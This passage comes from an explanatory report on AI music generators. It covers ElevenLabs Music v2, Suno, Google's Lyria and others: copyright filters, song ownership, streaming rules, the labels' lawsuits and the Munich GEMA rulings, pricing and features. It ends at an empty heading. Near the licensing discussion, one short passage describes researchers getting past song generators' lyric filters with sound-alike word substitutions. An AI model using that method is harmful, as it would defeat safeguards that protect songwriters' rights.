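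ElevenLabs' API also rejects composition plans whose styles include copyrighted content, and suggests an alternative. The suggestion might replace a singer's name with a description of her voice. This stops the most direct request for an imitation, but a user can write the same description from the start. The Music Terms separately ban imitating a recognisable artist in a misleading way, which a list of forbidden names can't enforce.

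The Kobalt client note that Music Business Worldwide obtained in 2025 mentioned a further safeguard, in which an outside company would check the output for copyrighted material after generation. The note concerned a deal for Eleven Music Pro, so the same system may not check songs from Music v2.

Checking finished audio is useful because a model can repeat a melody that nobody asked for. Audio fingerprinting looks for matches with known recordings, so a detector that relies on it alone could miss a Dolly Parton melody sung in a new voice over new instruments.

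Software can compare melodies instead, but it needs a threshold for how much similarity is too much. Many unrelated songs share chords or a run of a few notes, so a strict threshold would block a lot of music that isn't copied, while a loose one would let some copies through. Either kind of detector can recognise only the songs in its database, which may not include a little-known, self-released song.

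ElevenLabs hasn't published how often its filters miss a copy or block an original track, so passing them is weak evidence that a song is safe to use.

### Can anyone own the song?

In the United States, a wholly generated song generally has no copyright. AI Musicpreneur cites the Copyright Office's position that AI-generated works without human authorship don't qualify. The Office concluded in January 2025 that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors.

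The human work in a song can still be protected. If Maya writes the lyrics, she can have copyright in them even though a model generated the tune and the performance. If she sings over a generated backing track, she can also have rights in her performance. Her choice and arrangement of sections might get some protection too, but this would not cover the generated audio in each section. Typing "a sad country song about a night train" and downloading the result gives her none of these rights.

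ElevenLabs' terms let customers keep all rights in their output "as between you and ElevenLabs", so the company won't claim the song for itself. But the contract can't give either party a copyright that the law withholds, and it doesn't bind anyone else.

Suppose a bakery generates an instrumental jingle and uses it in online advertisements, as ElevenLabs allows. A rival then copies the jingle. The bakery could use copyright to stop the rival only if it owned a copyright in the jingle, and it probably doesn't. Trade mark law might help if customers had come to associate the tune with the bakery, but that is a separate claim and harder to prove.

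A rival with a similar tune might not have copied it. ElevenLabs warns in its general terms that two customers may get the same or similar output, and that neither has any right to the other's version. A business that needs a tune nobody else can use should have a person write at least the melody.

The distinction also affects anyone who sells music. A composer usually promises a film company or record label that she owns the work and can transfer exclusive rights to it. If the track is fully generated, she may have no exclusive rights to transfer, whatever plan she was on, so she should disclose how she made it before signing.

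### Releasing a song on streaming services

Musicians usually reach Spotify, Apple Music and similar services through a distributor, which can have its own rules on AI. LabelGrid, one such distributor, tells customers in its guide *AI Tool Commercial Rights* to fill in separate fields for AI-generated audio and AI composition. It may also ask for a receipt or screenshot as proof that the musician had a paid plan. It wants written consent from anyone whose voice is cloned, and an AI-generated cover needs a licence for the original composition.

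LabelGrid's guide is less reliable on ElevenLabs' terms. It says any paid plan covers streaming release, but the Starter plan doesn't. It warns that the AI company usually keeps the copyright, whereas ElevenLabs leaves any rights with the customer. It also says Eleven Music shares royalties with rights holders, although no clause in the Music Terms takes a share of a customer's streaming income. LabelGrid advises checking each tool's current licence.

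ElevenLabs makes customers responsible for following each service's rules on labelling AI music. Any mark the company adds to a track doesn't count as the customer's disclosure. A musician who leaves the distributor's AI fields blank could therefore break ElevenLabs' terms as well as the distributor's.

Disclosure can affect how many people hear a song. Deezer, a French streaming service, labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer reported in "AI music toggle lets users filter content" (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

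Deezer's policy covers only fully generated tracks, so a singer who records her own vocals over a Music v2 backing may avoid the AI label. ElevenLabs permits users on the Creator plan and above to release complete Music v2 songs, but Deezer will leave those songs out of its recommendations.

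## Lawsuits and settlements over AI music training

A company that trains a model on music without permission may face claims from everyone who owns rights in that music. These owners can ask for damages and a court order against the model. The lawsuits against Suno and Udio show how large this risk can become, and training licences are meant to remove it.

### The labels' case against Suno and Udio

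In June 2024, the three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio's developer, Uncharted Labs, over the recordings in their training data. The Suno case is in Massachusetts, and the Uncharted Labs case is in New York.

PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) that the labels' complaint against Suno named only 560 recordings, as examples, because Suno wouldn't disclose what it had trained on. Suno answered in 2024 that it had used tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included the labels'. The labels later got access to the training data and asked to add 61,026 works to the case. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate suit, so Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings.

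The number of recordings matters because US courts can award damages for each work infringed without proof of actual loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. If every recording counts separately, the labels could win up to $84 million in the 2024 case and about $9 billion in the 2026 case. At the usual minimum, damages in the 2026 case would be about $45 million.

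In its reply of 20 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a download tool called YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. The labels also allege that Suno bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a technical barrier to saving its audio as files. US law separately bans bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, so Suno could win the argument about copying and still lose this claim.

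### Was the training fair use?

Suno's main defence is fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original.

Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process, unseen by the public, to make a new product. This argument is most convincing if the model learns only general patterns, such as how a bass line supports a chord. Nobody owns those patterns, and US copyright in a recording doesn't stop other musicians from imitating its sound. On this view, the labels are using hidden copies as an excuse to block competition that the law allows. Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, alleging that they want to extend a monopoly over music.

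Earlier cases give this defence some support. US courts have accepted hidden copies as fair use when programmers made them to reverse-engineer software. In 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* also found, on the evidence before them, that training language models on books was fair use.

The labels reply with a theory called market dilution, which holds that large numbers of generated songs can reduce what musicians earn even if none copies a particular record. They cite a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily new uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of lost income, because royalties depend mainly on streams, and AI tracks get few streams on Deezer.

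The labels have a stronger argument about how Suno got the music. The source of training data mattered in Anthropic's case, where the judge accepted the company's training as fair use but not its library of pirated books, and Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book. The settlement covers roughly 482,000 books and totals more than $1.4 billion, according to *KI-Flash* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm SKW Schwarz.

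The labels can also argue that the licences AI companies now sign show that developers will pay for training music, so a developer that takes it for free deprives the owners of income. Suno could answer that this argument is circular, because the labels have lost a fee only if the law required Suno to pay one.

The US Copyright Office took a position close to the labels' in a 2025 report. As Modrzejewski and colleagues summarise it, the Office thinks that using copyrighted works commercially and at large scale to generate competing material goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially when the works were accessed illegally. The report is policy analysis that courts don't have to follow.

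The labels also gained a precedent in September 2026, when a US appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters against an AI company that had copied its material to build training data. Trade bodies for the recording and music publishing industries had backed Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). However, the product in that case was a legal research tool, not a generator of new works. The court also doesn't hear appeals from Massachusetts or New York, so the judges in the music cases can consider its reasoning but don't have to follow it.

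### Settlements and new licences

The three record groups and two AI companies make six separate disputes. Three have ended in settlements:

| Record group | Dispute with Suno | Dispute with Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Open | Settlement announced 29 October 2025 |
| Warner | Settlement announced 25 November 2025 | Settlement announced 19 November 2025 |
| Sony | Open | Open |

The settlements came with plans for licensed products. They aren't rulings, so they don't establish whether Suno or Udio broke the law.

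Suno named more partners on 9 September 2026. Its chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote in *Introducing v6* that the company had developed its new models with industry partners "including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe". BMG is a large record company and music publisher. Believe also licenses music to ElevenLabs. Suno plans to retire its earlier models as v6 becomes available.

The press article *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) went further than the announcement by presenting the new models as a result of the Warner deal. But Shulman doesn't specify what music Suno used to train v6, and "developed with" partners is as vague as ElevenLabs' phrase "built in partnership with".

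Universal and Sony filed their new suit nine days later, and it also covers v6. Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the companies argue Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the alleged method includes using songs generated by earlier models and data on which songs users preferred.

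If an older model was trained on a Universal recording, Suno could use that model to generate thousands of songs, then train v6 on the most popular ones. V6 would then have learned something from Universal's music without being trained on it directly. No court has decided whether Suno did this or whether it would be illegal.

### What one deal can and can't settle

A developer that licenses music before training has permission for the copies it makes. ElevenLabs claims to have done this. A settlement over past training ends one owner's claim about copies already made, but the model may still contain what it learned from other owners' music. A licence for a new model permits future training but doesn't excuse earlier copying unless the contract also covers it. Suno has both a settlement and a licence with Warner, but neither with Universal or Sony.

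A rights holder can settle only its own claims, so Suno's deal with Warner doesn't affect a claim from Sony. A single song can also lead to claims over both the recording and the composition. Warner's settlement may cover the recording of Alphaville's "Forever Young", which came out on a Warner label in 1984. The songwriters have separate rights in the composition, and a German court ruled against Suno over it eight months after the settlement.

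Musicians who played on a recording may also have a claim against the label. The American Federation of Musicians sued companies in the Universal and Warner groups in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The union alleges that its agreements required the labels to notify it and pay musicians when licensing recordings to Suno and Udio. No court has ruled on this. The dispute is about contracts between the union and the labels, so an AI company can have a valid licence even if the musicians haven't received their share.

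### The US cases still open

| Case | Court | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, 2024 | Massachusetts | 560 recordings | Motions that could decide the case are due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, 2026 | Massachusetts | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 |
| Sony v. Udio's developer, 2024 | New York | Recordings in Udio's training data | The court refused to let Sony expand the case |
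| Sony's additional suit | New York | Thousands more recordings | Sony filed it after that refusal |
| Jason Isbell and others v. Suno | Massachusetts | Musicians' identifying attributes | The musicians proposed a class action |
| Owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights v. Suno | California | Copyright, voices and likenesses | The owners filed separate suits, reported in November 2026 |

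None of these cases has produced a ruling on fair use. In June, Tech Times expected a pivotal decision that summer, but the schedule has since changed. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 28 January 2027 as the new deadline for initial expert reports in the 2024 Suno case. A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of that year.

Suno wants the 2026 case to wait for that decision because the two cases involve the same defences and many of the same facts. Saylor had already raised the possibility of a pause in his August order. It is unclear whether he has granted it.

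The additional New York suit is almost certainly against Uncharted Labs, Udio's developer. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed it after failing to expand its original suit there. Uncharted Labs was the defendant in that original suit.

Some newer lawsuits concern musicians' identities as well as the copying of songs. Jason Isbell, a Grammy-winning songwriter, and several other musicians accuse Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights make similar allegations about voice, image and likeness and want hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*. If courts accept such claims, developers might need the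 singer's permission as well as licences for the recording and the composition.

### Two judgments in Munich

German courts have moved faster. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, has won two cases at the Munich Regional Court. Both rulings depended on memorisation, which occurs when a model can reproduce particular works from its training data.

The Munich court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025 over the lyrics of nine German songs. Very simple prompts had led ChatGPT to output complete lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by the Swiss collecting society SUISA. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that both the copies and the outputs infringed copyright. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large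 collections, but the court decided that this exception didn't apply. It also held OpenAI, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs, according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The judgment against Suno followed on 31 July 2026. It covers six compositions: "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that Suno had ignored repeated requests to license the works.

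GEMA's dispute with Suno concerned the music rather than the lyrics. GEMA gave Suno's software each song's title, original lyrics and style, but no instructions about the melody. SKW Schwarz reports that GEMA used between four and 176 prompts per song. Suno argued that its model stored only general patterns and that GEMA had produced the similarities to the original songs by prompting it persistently.

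The court found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorised the songs. This finding is persuasive, because lyrics can hint at a tune's rhythm but not its notes, so a close match in melody must have come largely from the model. However, the 176 prompts suggest that some songs were hard to retrieve. GEMA lost one of its claims because the court wasn't satisfied that the public could retrieve the works whenever it wanted.

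Courts have also disagreed over Suno's argument about general patterns. The Munich judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains a recognisable copy. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), this contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The European Union's highest court is due to consider memorisation in a case about Google's Gemini.

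The Munich court also applied US law to the copies Suno made in the United States. It rejected fair use on all four factors, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection and its outputs could replace the originals. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the court distinguished the cases against Anthropic and Meta, in which nobody had shown that the outputs closely copied the training books. American judges aren't bound by the German court's reading of US law, but similar evidence would make the strongest version of Suno's defence much harder to maintain, because a model that can reproduce a song has learned more than general patterns.

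The court ordered Suno to stop training on the six works, storing them in its models and offering models trained on them in Germany. It also held Suno liable for damages, but hasn't yet set the amount. Its findings cover only those works and two versions of the model, so they don't settle whether v6 infringes anything.

Suno said it disagreed with the July judgment and was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). In a statement quoted by iMusician, it said it had trained its models "to create new songs, not reproduce existing ones". The judgment was open to appeal, and it is unclear whether Suno has filed one.

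### Has anyone sued ElevenLabs over music?

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no lawsuit against ElevenLabs over music training, only suits against other companies. The search didn't include court records, so it could have missed a case the press hasn't covered.

The lack of a known lawsuit fits ElevenLabs' account of its training data but doesn't confirm it. Universal and Sony could list 60,202 recordings in their new complaint only because they had seen Suno's data during the first case. ElevenLabs hasn't published a list of the songs it used to train Music v2, so a songwriter whose work it had used without permission might have no way of knowing.

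### How far licensing still sets ElevenLabs apart

When ElevenLabs launched Music v1 in August 2025, it had licensing partners, while all three major record groups were suing its two best-known rivals, Suno and Udio. That contrast is much weaker now. Believe works with both ElevenLabs and Suno. Universal has agreements with both ElevenLabs and Udio, although its ElevenLabs agreement covers a separate platform. Suno has Warner, a major record group, as a partner in v6, while ElevenLabs has announced no major-label licence for its general music models.

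ElevenLabs wasn't the first to train on licensed music. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that MusicGen's developers used about 20,000 hours of it in 2023 and named the sources. Stability AI reports that it trained the larger Stable Audio 3 models on licensed recordings from the music library AudioSparx and freely licensed ones from the website Freesound. Both have therefore disclosed more about their sources than ElevenLabs has for Music v2. Licensed data is also getting easier to buy. In July 2026, GEMA launched a collection of around 178,000 sound files for AI developers, according to Bristows.

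The main remaining difference between the companies is their history. According to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*, ElevenLabs says it trained on cleared music from the start. If this is true, it has no past unlicensed training to settle over. Suno has admitted taking training audio from YouTube and still faces claims from Universal, Sony, GEMA and others, which new licences can't remove unless the claimants agree.

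A business that depends on one of these tools could lose access to it if a court orders the developer to withdraw the model, as the Munich court did for Germany, or awards damages large enough to threaten the company. ElevenLabs carries less of this risk if its account of its training data is accurate, but customers can't check that.

A licence also doesn't stop a model from memorising songs. Research reviewed by Modrzejewski and colleagues found that diffusion models for audio memorise more when their training sets are smaller. Licensed collections are often smaller than those taken from the web, so a model trained on licensed music could in some cases be more likely to repeat it. A song's owner may have allowed ElevenLabs to train on it without allowing customers to release a copy.

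ElevenLabs bans song titles and recognisable lyrics in prompts, so its rules would forbid the prompts that GEMA used against Suno. But researchers have got past the lyric filters of other song generators by replacing words with others that sound the same. The models had linked the sounds of the words to particular songs, so the altered lyrics still led them to reproduce the music.

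## Competition with Suno, Google and others

ElevenLabs' three music products compete with different companies. ElevenMusic is an alternative to Suno for people who want to make and share songs. ElevenCreative competes with stock music libraries and other AI tools. ElevenAPI competes with Google and several smaller companies that sell music generation to developers.

### What ElevenLabs charges

The free ElevenMusic plan allows five tracks a day. Pro costs $9.99 a month, or $7.99 a month with annual billing, according to AI Musicpreneur. Pro allows 400 tracks a month, or 2.5 cents each at the monthly price if all 400 are used. ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* lists other Pro benefits, including cover art, statistics on each song and stem separation, which splits a song into parts such as vocals and drums. The page also lists a limit of 10 lossless downloads a month, but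 that figure probably predates the September rules, which allow 400.

Pro subscribers can earn money when other people play or remix their songs in the app. They first need 11,000 lifetime streams, according to AI Musicpreneur.

Developers pay for the API by the minute, at a price The Decoder reported as $0.15 at launch and ElevenLabs still charged in mid-November. At that rate, a three-minute track costs $0.45 and 1,000 of them cost $450, before tax. With Music v2, ElevenLabs cut its music prices by "up to 50%" for the API and up to 40% for self-serve ElevenCreative customers. If the full 50% applied, the same 1,000 tracks cost $900 before the cut.

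A developer can pay as they go or take a monthly plan with minutes included:

| Plan | Monthly price | Minutes of music through the API | Three-minute tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 3 | 1 |
| Starter | $6 | 40 | 13 |
| Creator | $22 | 147 | 49 |
| Pro | $99 | 660 | 220 |
| Scale | $299 | 1,993 | 664 |
| Business | $990 | 6,600 | 2,200 |

Music works out at 15 cents a minute on every paid plan, so larger plans offer no volume discount. The reason to choose a larger plan is the rights it includes, such as the right to release music on streaming services, which starts with the Creator plan.

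ElevenCreative appears to cost more. A video maker on the Starter plan gets 17 minutes a month, which works out to about 35 cents a minute, or just over a dollar for a three-minute track.

Discarded versions are also billed, so a producer who generates four versions of each track through the API and keeps one pays $1.80 for it. Customising the model on a company's own tracks costs another $1.50 each time, a trivial amount for a brand that wants all its advertisements to sound alike.

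### Suno in May 2026

Suno released v5 in September 2025, eight months before Music v2. Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, credits v5 with more coherent song structure and a memory for voices and instruments that lasts from one generation to the next. By the time Music v2 appeared, v5.5 had replaced v5 as Suno's best model, following its announcement on 26 March 2026 (Shulman, *Suno v5.5*, 2026).

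Composition plans let Music v2 users control timing more precisely than v5's main song generator did. But songwriters rarely need such precision, such as a chorus of exactly 16 seconds, and developers couldn't use the plans with Music v2 until June.

Suno had stronger features for controlling the singer's voice. The memory in v5 was meant to keep the same voice from song to song, as someone making an album would want, while ElevenLabs promised continuity only within a track. Suno v5.5 added Voices, which lets subscribers generate songs in their own singing voice. The user records or uploads some singing and then speaks a random phrase, and Suno checks that the two voices match. This makes it harder to clone someone else's voice, and only the voice's owner can use it.

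Suno also introduced Custom Models, and each subscriber can tune up to three on their own songs. ElevenLabs' equivalent, Finetunes, works inside ElevenCreative. ElevenLabs screens the uploaded tracks for copyrighted material, but qualifying enterprise customers can skip this check for music they fully own and control.

The two consumer subscriptions cost almost the same. Suno Pro was $10 a month, or $8 with annual billing, for up to 500 songs. At the monthly price, that is 2 cents a song, compared with 2.5 cents on ElevenMusic Pro. Suno's June 2026 list of plans, *Start making music for free*, also included ten songs a day for free users, twice ElevenMusic's allowance. Suno's free users got an older model, v4.5, while ElevenLabs announced Music v2 for ElevenMusic without limiting it to subscribers.

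Suno's paying users could download as many songs as they liked and use new ones commercially. ElevenLabs was at the time directing commercial users away from ElevenMusic and towards its more expensive professional products. In blind tests, listeners also preferred Suno v5's instrumental music to Music v2's. Suno was better value in May for people who only wanted to write and release songs. Music v2 had more to offer developers, advertisers and anyone who cared about ElevenLabs' claim to have trained only on licensed data.

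### Suno's editing studio

Suno Studio is a browser-based digital audio workstation (DAW), software for recording, arranging and mixing music. It comes with the $30 Premier plan but not with Pro. The first version, from September 2025, let users generate separate vocals, drums or synthesisers to fit existing audio and arrange them on a timeline, according to the press release *Suno introduces Suno Studio*.

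TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio* describes making a pop song, replacing the drums with a beat from another result and removing an effects track. The reviewer found this "pretty easy" but couldn't ask for a solo with a particular player's phrasing.

The second version of Studio came out on 13 August 2026. *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026) calls MIDI the most requested addition. MIDI stores notes as instructions (which pitch, when and how hard) instead of recorded sound, so a musician can correct one wrong note without changing the rest. A MIDI melody can also serve as a prompt, so a user can play a tune on a keyboard and have the model turn it into, say, a string part. A chat bar accepts requests in plain language and can build new audio effects from a description.

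Composer, the editor in ElevenMusic, mainly works on sections of a song, such as a verse or chorus. Studio also lets a producer edit the layers within a section, for example by keeping the vocals and replacing the bass. ElevenCreative has a timeline too, but White describes it as a place to put music alongside voiceover, captions and sound effects. It can also score a video automatically. These features make it more useful to a video editor than to someone mixing a record.

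According to Suno's help guide, Studio can't run VST or Audio Units plugins, the standard formats for the instruments and effects that many producers already own. It doesn't run on phones. Some new parts land slightly before or after the beat, and Suno advises users to check them against the metronome.

### What changed in September

Suno began limiting downloads on 3 September, six days before it released v6. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) presents the limits as a way to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Suno's November 2025 settlement with Warner had already included download caps, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* points out.

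| Suno plan | Monthly price | Songs a user can generate | Downloads | Price per download at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 a day | 7 in total, personal use only | – |
| Pro | $10 | 500 a month | 20 a month | $0.50 |
| Premier | $30 | 2,000 a month | 60 a month | $0.50 |

One song counts as one download, even if the user saves it in several formats or also downloads its stems. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month, and the limits apply to songs made before September too, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. People who opened free accounts after the change get only occasional trial downloads, according to *Suno Download Limits*, a guide by Suno's competitor Mubert that draws on Suno's help pages. Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) also lists a Platinum plan at $120 a month, with 120 downloads and a large video allowance.

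A Suno subscriber has to use one of their downloads on a song before releasing, selling or licensing it. Suno's terms forbid recording the song as it plays instead. Remixes of other users' songs are limited to non-commercial use on every plan, even after a download.

Under the new rules, Suno charges little for attempts but limits how many songs customers can export, while ElevenAPI charges for every attempt and lets them keep every result. A musician who wants 20 finished three-minute songs a month and needs ten attempts at each would pay $10 for Suno Pro or 20 × 10 × $0.45 = $90 for ElevenAPI. If every first attempt is good enough, ElevenAPI costs $9.

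For large numbers of tracks, however, ElevenAPI is cheaper than buying extra Suno downloads, which cost $2.99 each according to the newsletter Roo Knows. At that price, 1,000 downloads in a month would cost a Premier subscriber $30 + 940 × $2.99, or about $2,841, against $450 through ElevenAPI for one attempt each. Premier subscribers can avoid the extra charge by using Studio's unlimited exports, but they have to open and export each project by hand.

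ElevenMusic is now more generous than Suno with downloads. Its free users can download five lossless files a day, so they can exceed Suno's lifetime allowance on the second day. They still have to check what the ElevenMusic terms let them do with the files.

Suno's v6 is a family of three models. The standard v6 follows instructions most closely, v6-wild gives less predictable results, and v6-mini is faster and open to free users. Subscribers can describe changes in ordinary language, such as a chorus sung by a gospel choir, or combine the vocals of one of their songs with the drums of another. They can also start a song from a picture or a video.

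Shulman writes that Suno's v6 can change a single word of the lyrics and leave the rest of the song intact. With Music v2, a developer has to regenerate at least three seconds. If v6 works as he describes, it is better suited to fixing one wrong word, though Suno has published no measurements of how much the surrounding music changes.

Suno has retired its earlier models, which is a drawback for people who liked them. They can still extend or remix an old song, but only with the new models, so the result may sound different. ElevenLabs kept Music v2 available after releasing Music v2.5, so a game studio can keep generating music in the style it started with.

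In a blind vocal test, evaluators showed no clear preference between Music v2.5 and Music v2, and Suno v6 was well ahead of both. The new rules on downloads and rights probably mattered more to ElevenMusic users than the release of v2.5 did.

Suno's licensing also moved closer to ElevenLabs'. In Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its users' data, and applied technical and preference lessons from earlier models. Universal and Sony dispute that this makes the model clean. Suno's partnership with Believe still helps musicians in practice, because in April Believe had blocked distribution of songs made with Suno.

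### How large the two companies are

Suno told Axios that more than 100 million people have used its service. It has over 2 million paying subscribers and passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February 2026. That averages about $12.50 per subscriber per month, slightly more than the price of Suno's Pro plan. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June.

ElevenLabs is worth more and earns more, but mostly from other products. It was valued at $11 billion in February and reported more than $500 million in annual revenue in May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice partners with ElevenLabs to power AI music creation tools*. That revenue includes synthetic speech, so it doesn't show how many people pay for Music v2.

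The two companies are also moving into each other's markets. In October, Suno launched Speech, for poems, meditations and other spoken audio. *Introducing Visuals* (Brody, 2026) then announced a tool that makes video clips and lyric videos for Suno songs. ElevenCreative already combined speech, video and music, so a small business can now get some version of all three from either company.

### Google's Lyria and Flow Music

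Google can offer its music models to people who weren't looking for one. In February 2026 it added Lyria 3 to the Gemini app, its general AI assistant. *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026) describes 30-second tracks made from a sentence or a photo. They are long enough for a joke or a birthday greeting but too short for a whole song.

ProducerAI, a separate platform for musicians, joined Google that month, and Google later renamed it Flow Music. Users work through conversation, asking for a beat and then for more reverb or a heavier bass. In a feature called Spaces, they can describe a new instrument or effect, which Google's software builds and other users can adapt, according to Roman (2026), in *ProducerAI*. All the music made on the platform carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that identifies it as Google's.

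When Music v2 came out, Google's Flow Music ran on Lyria 3 Pro. Users could ask for intros, verses, choruses and bridges, so section-by-section writing wasn't unique to ElevenLabs. On 6 May, Forsgren (2026) announced in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that Believe would offer Flow Music to its artists. Google claims no ownership of what they make. It describes its training data more loosely than ElevenLabs does, as material it may use under its terms of service, partner agreements and "applicable law". "Applicable law" could include copying without a licence where that is legal.

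Google (2026) released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music on 29 July, with better pronunciation and easier control of tempo and length. Music v2 has no separate tempo setting, so Google's model might suit someone who needs music at a particular speed. They would still have to measure the result, because Google did not promise exact control.

By 4 September, Lyria 3.5 was also available in the Gemini app, Google's video editor Vids and the Gemini API (Google, *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini*, 2026). The app now offers both short and longer tracks. Developers who need only a loop or a preview can use the smaller Lyria 3 Clip, which makes 30-second MP3s. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3* lists text and images among the inputs. A team that already uses Gemini can add music without signing up with another supplier. Blind evaluators rated Lyria 3.5 somewhat above Music v2.

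### Udio and the smaller rivals

Udio was once Suno's closest competitor, but it disabled downloads after settling with Universal in October 2025, so users can't take their songs off the platform. That makes it unsuitable for video makers and for musicians who want to release a record. It may still suit people who enjoy making songs for their own sake. Toolradar lists a free plan and a paid one from $10.

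Stability AI released Stable Audio 3 within weeks of Music v2. It disclosed more about its training sources than ElevenLabs did, which could matter to buyers whose lawyers want that information. Toolradar lists the Stable Audio service from $12 a month.

Mureka and MiniMax, both from Chinese companies, compete mainly on quality. Evaluators rated Mureka's latest model well above Music v2 for songs with vocals, and MiniMax Music 3.0 about the same as Music v2. Buyers who care most about sound therefore have good reason to include Mureka in any trial. ElevenLabs' advantages over both are its editing tools and its published rules for commercial use.

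Some smaller suppliers have the lowest prices. Sonauto, which sells an API for whole songs, charges $0.06 per song regardless of length on its pay-as-you-go rate, so 1,000 songs cost $60 instead of $450. A second version in the same request costs half as much. The difference is large enough that a developer making background music for a free game should at least listen to both.

### Running an open model yourself

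A user can also avoid per-song fees by downloading a model such as ACE-Step 1.5, which can run on a home computer. Its developers report that it needs less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. They also report that it makes a full song in under 10 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, so 1,000 songs would take less than three hours.

YuE2 needs more memory, because its 3.58 billion parameters take up about 7.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting working memory. But it lets the user edit the song's written score, which ElevenLabs doesn't offer.

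The savings depend on volume. A studio that spent $1,000 on a graphics card would have to generate about 2,200 three-minute tracks to save that much in ElevenAPI fees, not counting electricity and staff time. A team that discards nine takes out of ten would reach that point after about 220 finished tracks.

ACE-Step 1.5 is released under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Licences for other open models vary, and a developer may publish the code and the trained model under different licences, so anyone planning to use YuE2 in a product should read the terms for the trained model itself. Even a permissive licence covers only the rights of the people who built the model. It doesn't protect users if an output repeats a songwriter's melody, and there may be no company to negotiate an indemnity with.

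Open models have an advantage over subscription services because nobody can withdraw them from users who have a copy. Suno's users could no longer generate with v5.5 after the company retired it, but a studio that has downloaded ACE-Step 1.5 can keep using that version indefinitely.

### Apps, interfaces and other companies' software

A consumer app becomes more valuable as people publish and remix songs in it. Suno has many more users than ElevenMusic, and its download limits give subscribers another reason to share songs inside the app. ElevenMusic offers payouts to attract artists and lets users save tracks directly to SoundCloud. It also includes Muse, a chat-based songwriting assistant that helps users turn an idea into a song.

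People use ElevenAPI through other companies' apps and may not know that ElevenLabs is involved. Suno's June plans were all for people using its own tools and included no developer interface, so ElevenLabs faced less competition from its main rival in the developer market than in the consumer market.

ElevenLabs can also reach the customers of established music programs by having its models built into them. Splice, which sells musicians short recordings called samples to use in their tracks, announced on 19 May that it would develop new tools on ElevenLabs' music models. It planned to release them later in 2026. Splice's existing AI tools draw on its catalogue of more than 3 million samples, and it pays the original creators when their sounds are used in something new. Neither company said whether the ElevenLabs tools would use the same payment scheme.

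The deal gives ElevenLabs access to producers who work in detail with individual sounds, the same group Suno is trying to attract with Studio. Splice had announced a separate AI partnership with Universal five months earlier. The ElevenLabs announcement didn't mention Music v2, which came out a week later.

Adobe (2026) has added music generation to Firefly, its collection of creative AI tools, and lists both ElevenLabs and Google among its model suppliers. That list covers speech and video as well as music, so it doesn't show which company's model generates the music. Designers who spend the day in Adobe's software may care more about the convenience of generating music there than about which model they're using.

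### Who has reason to choose which

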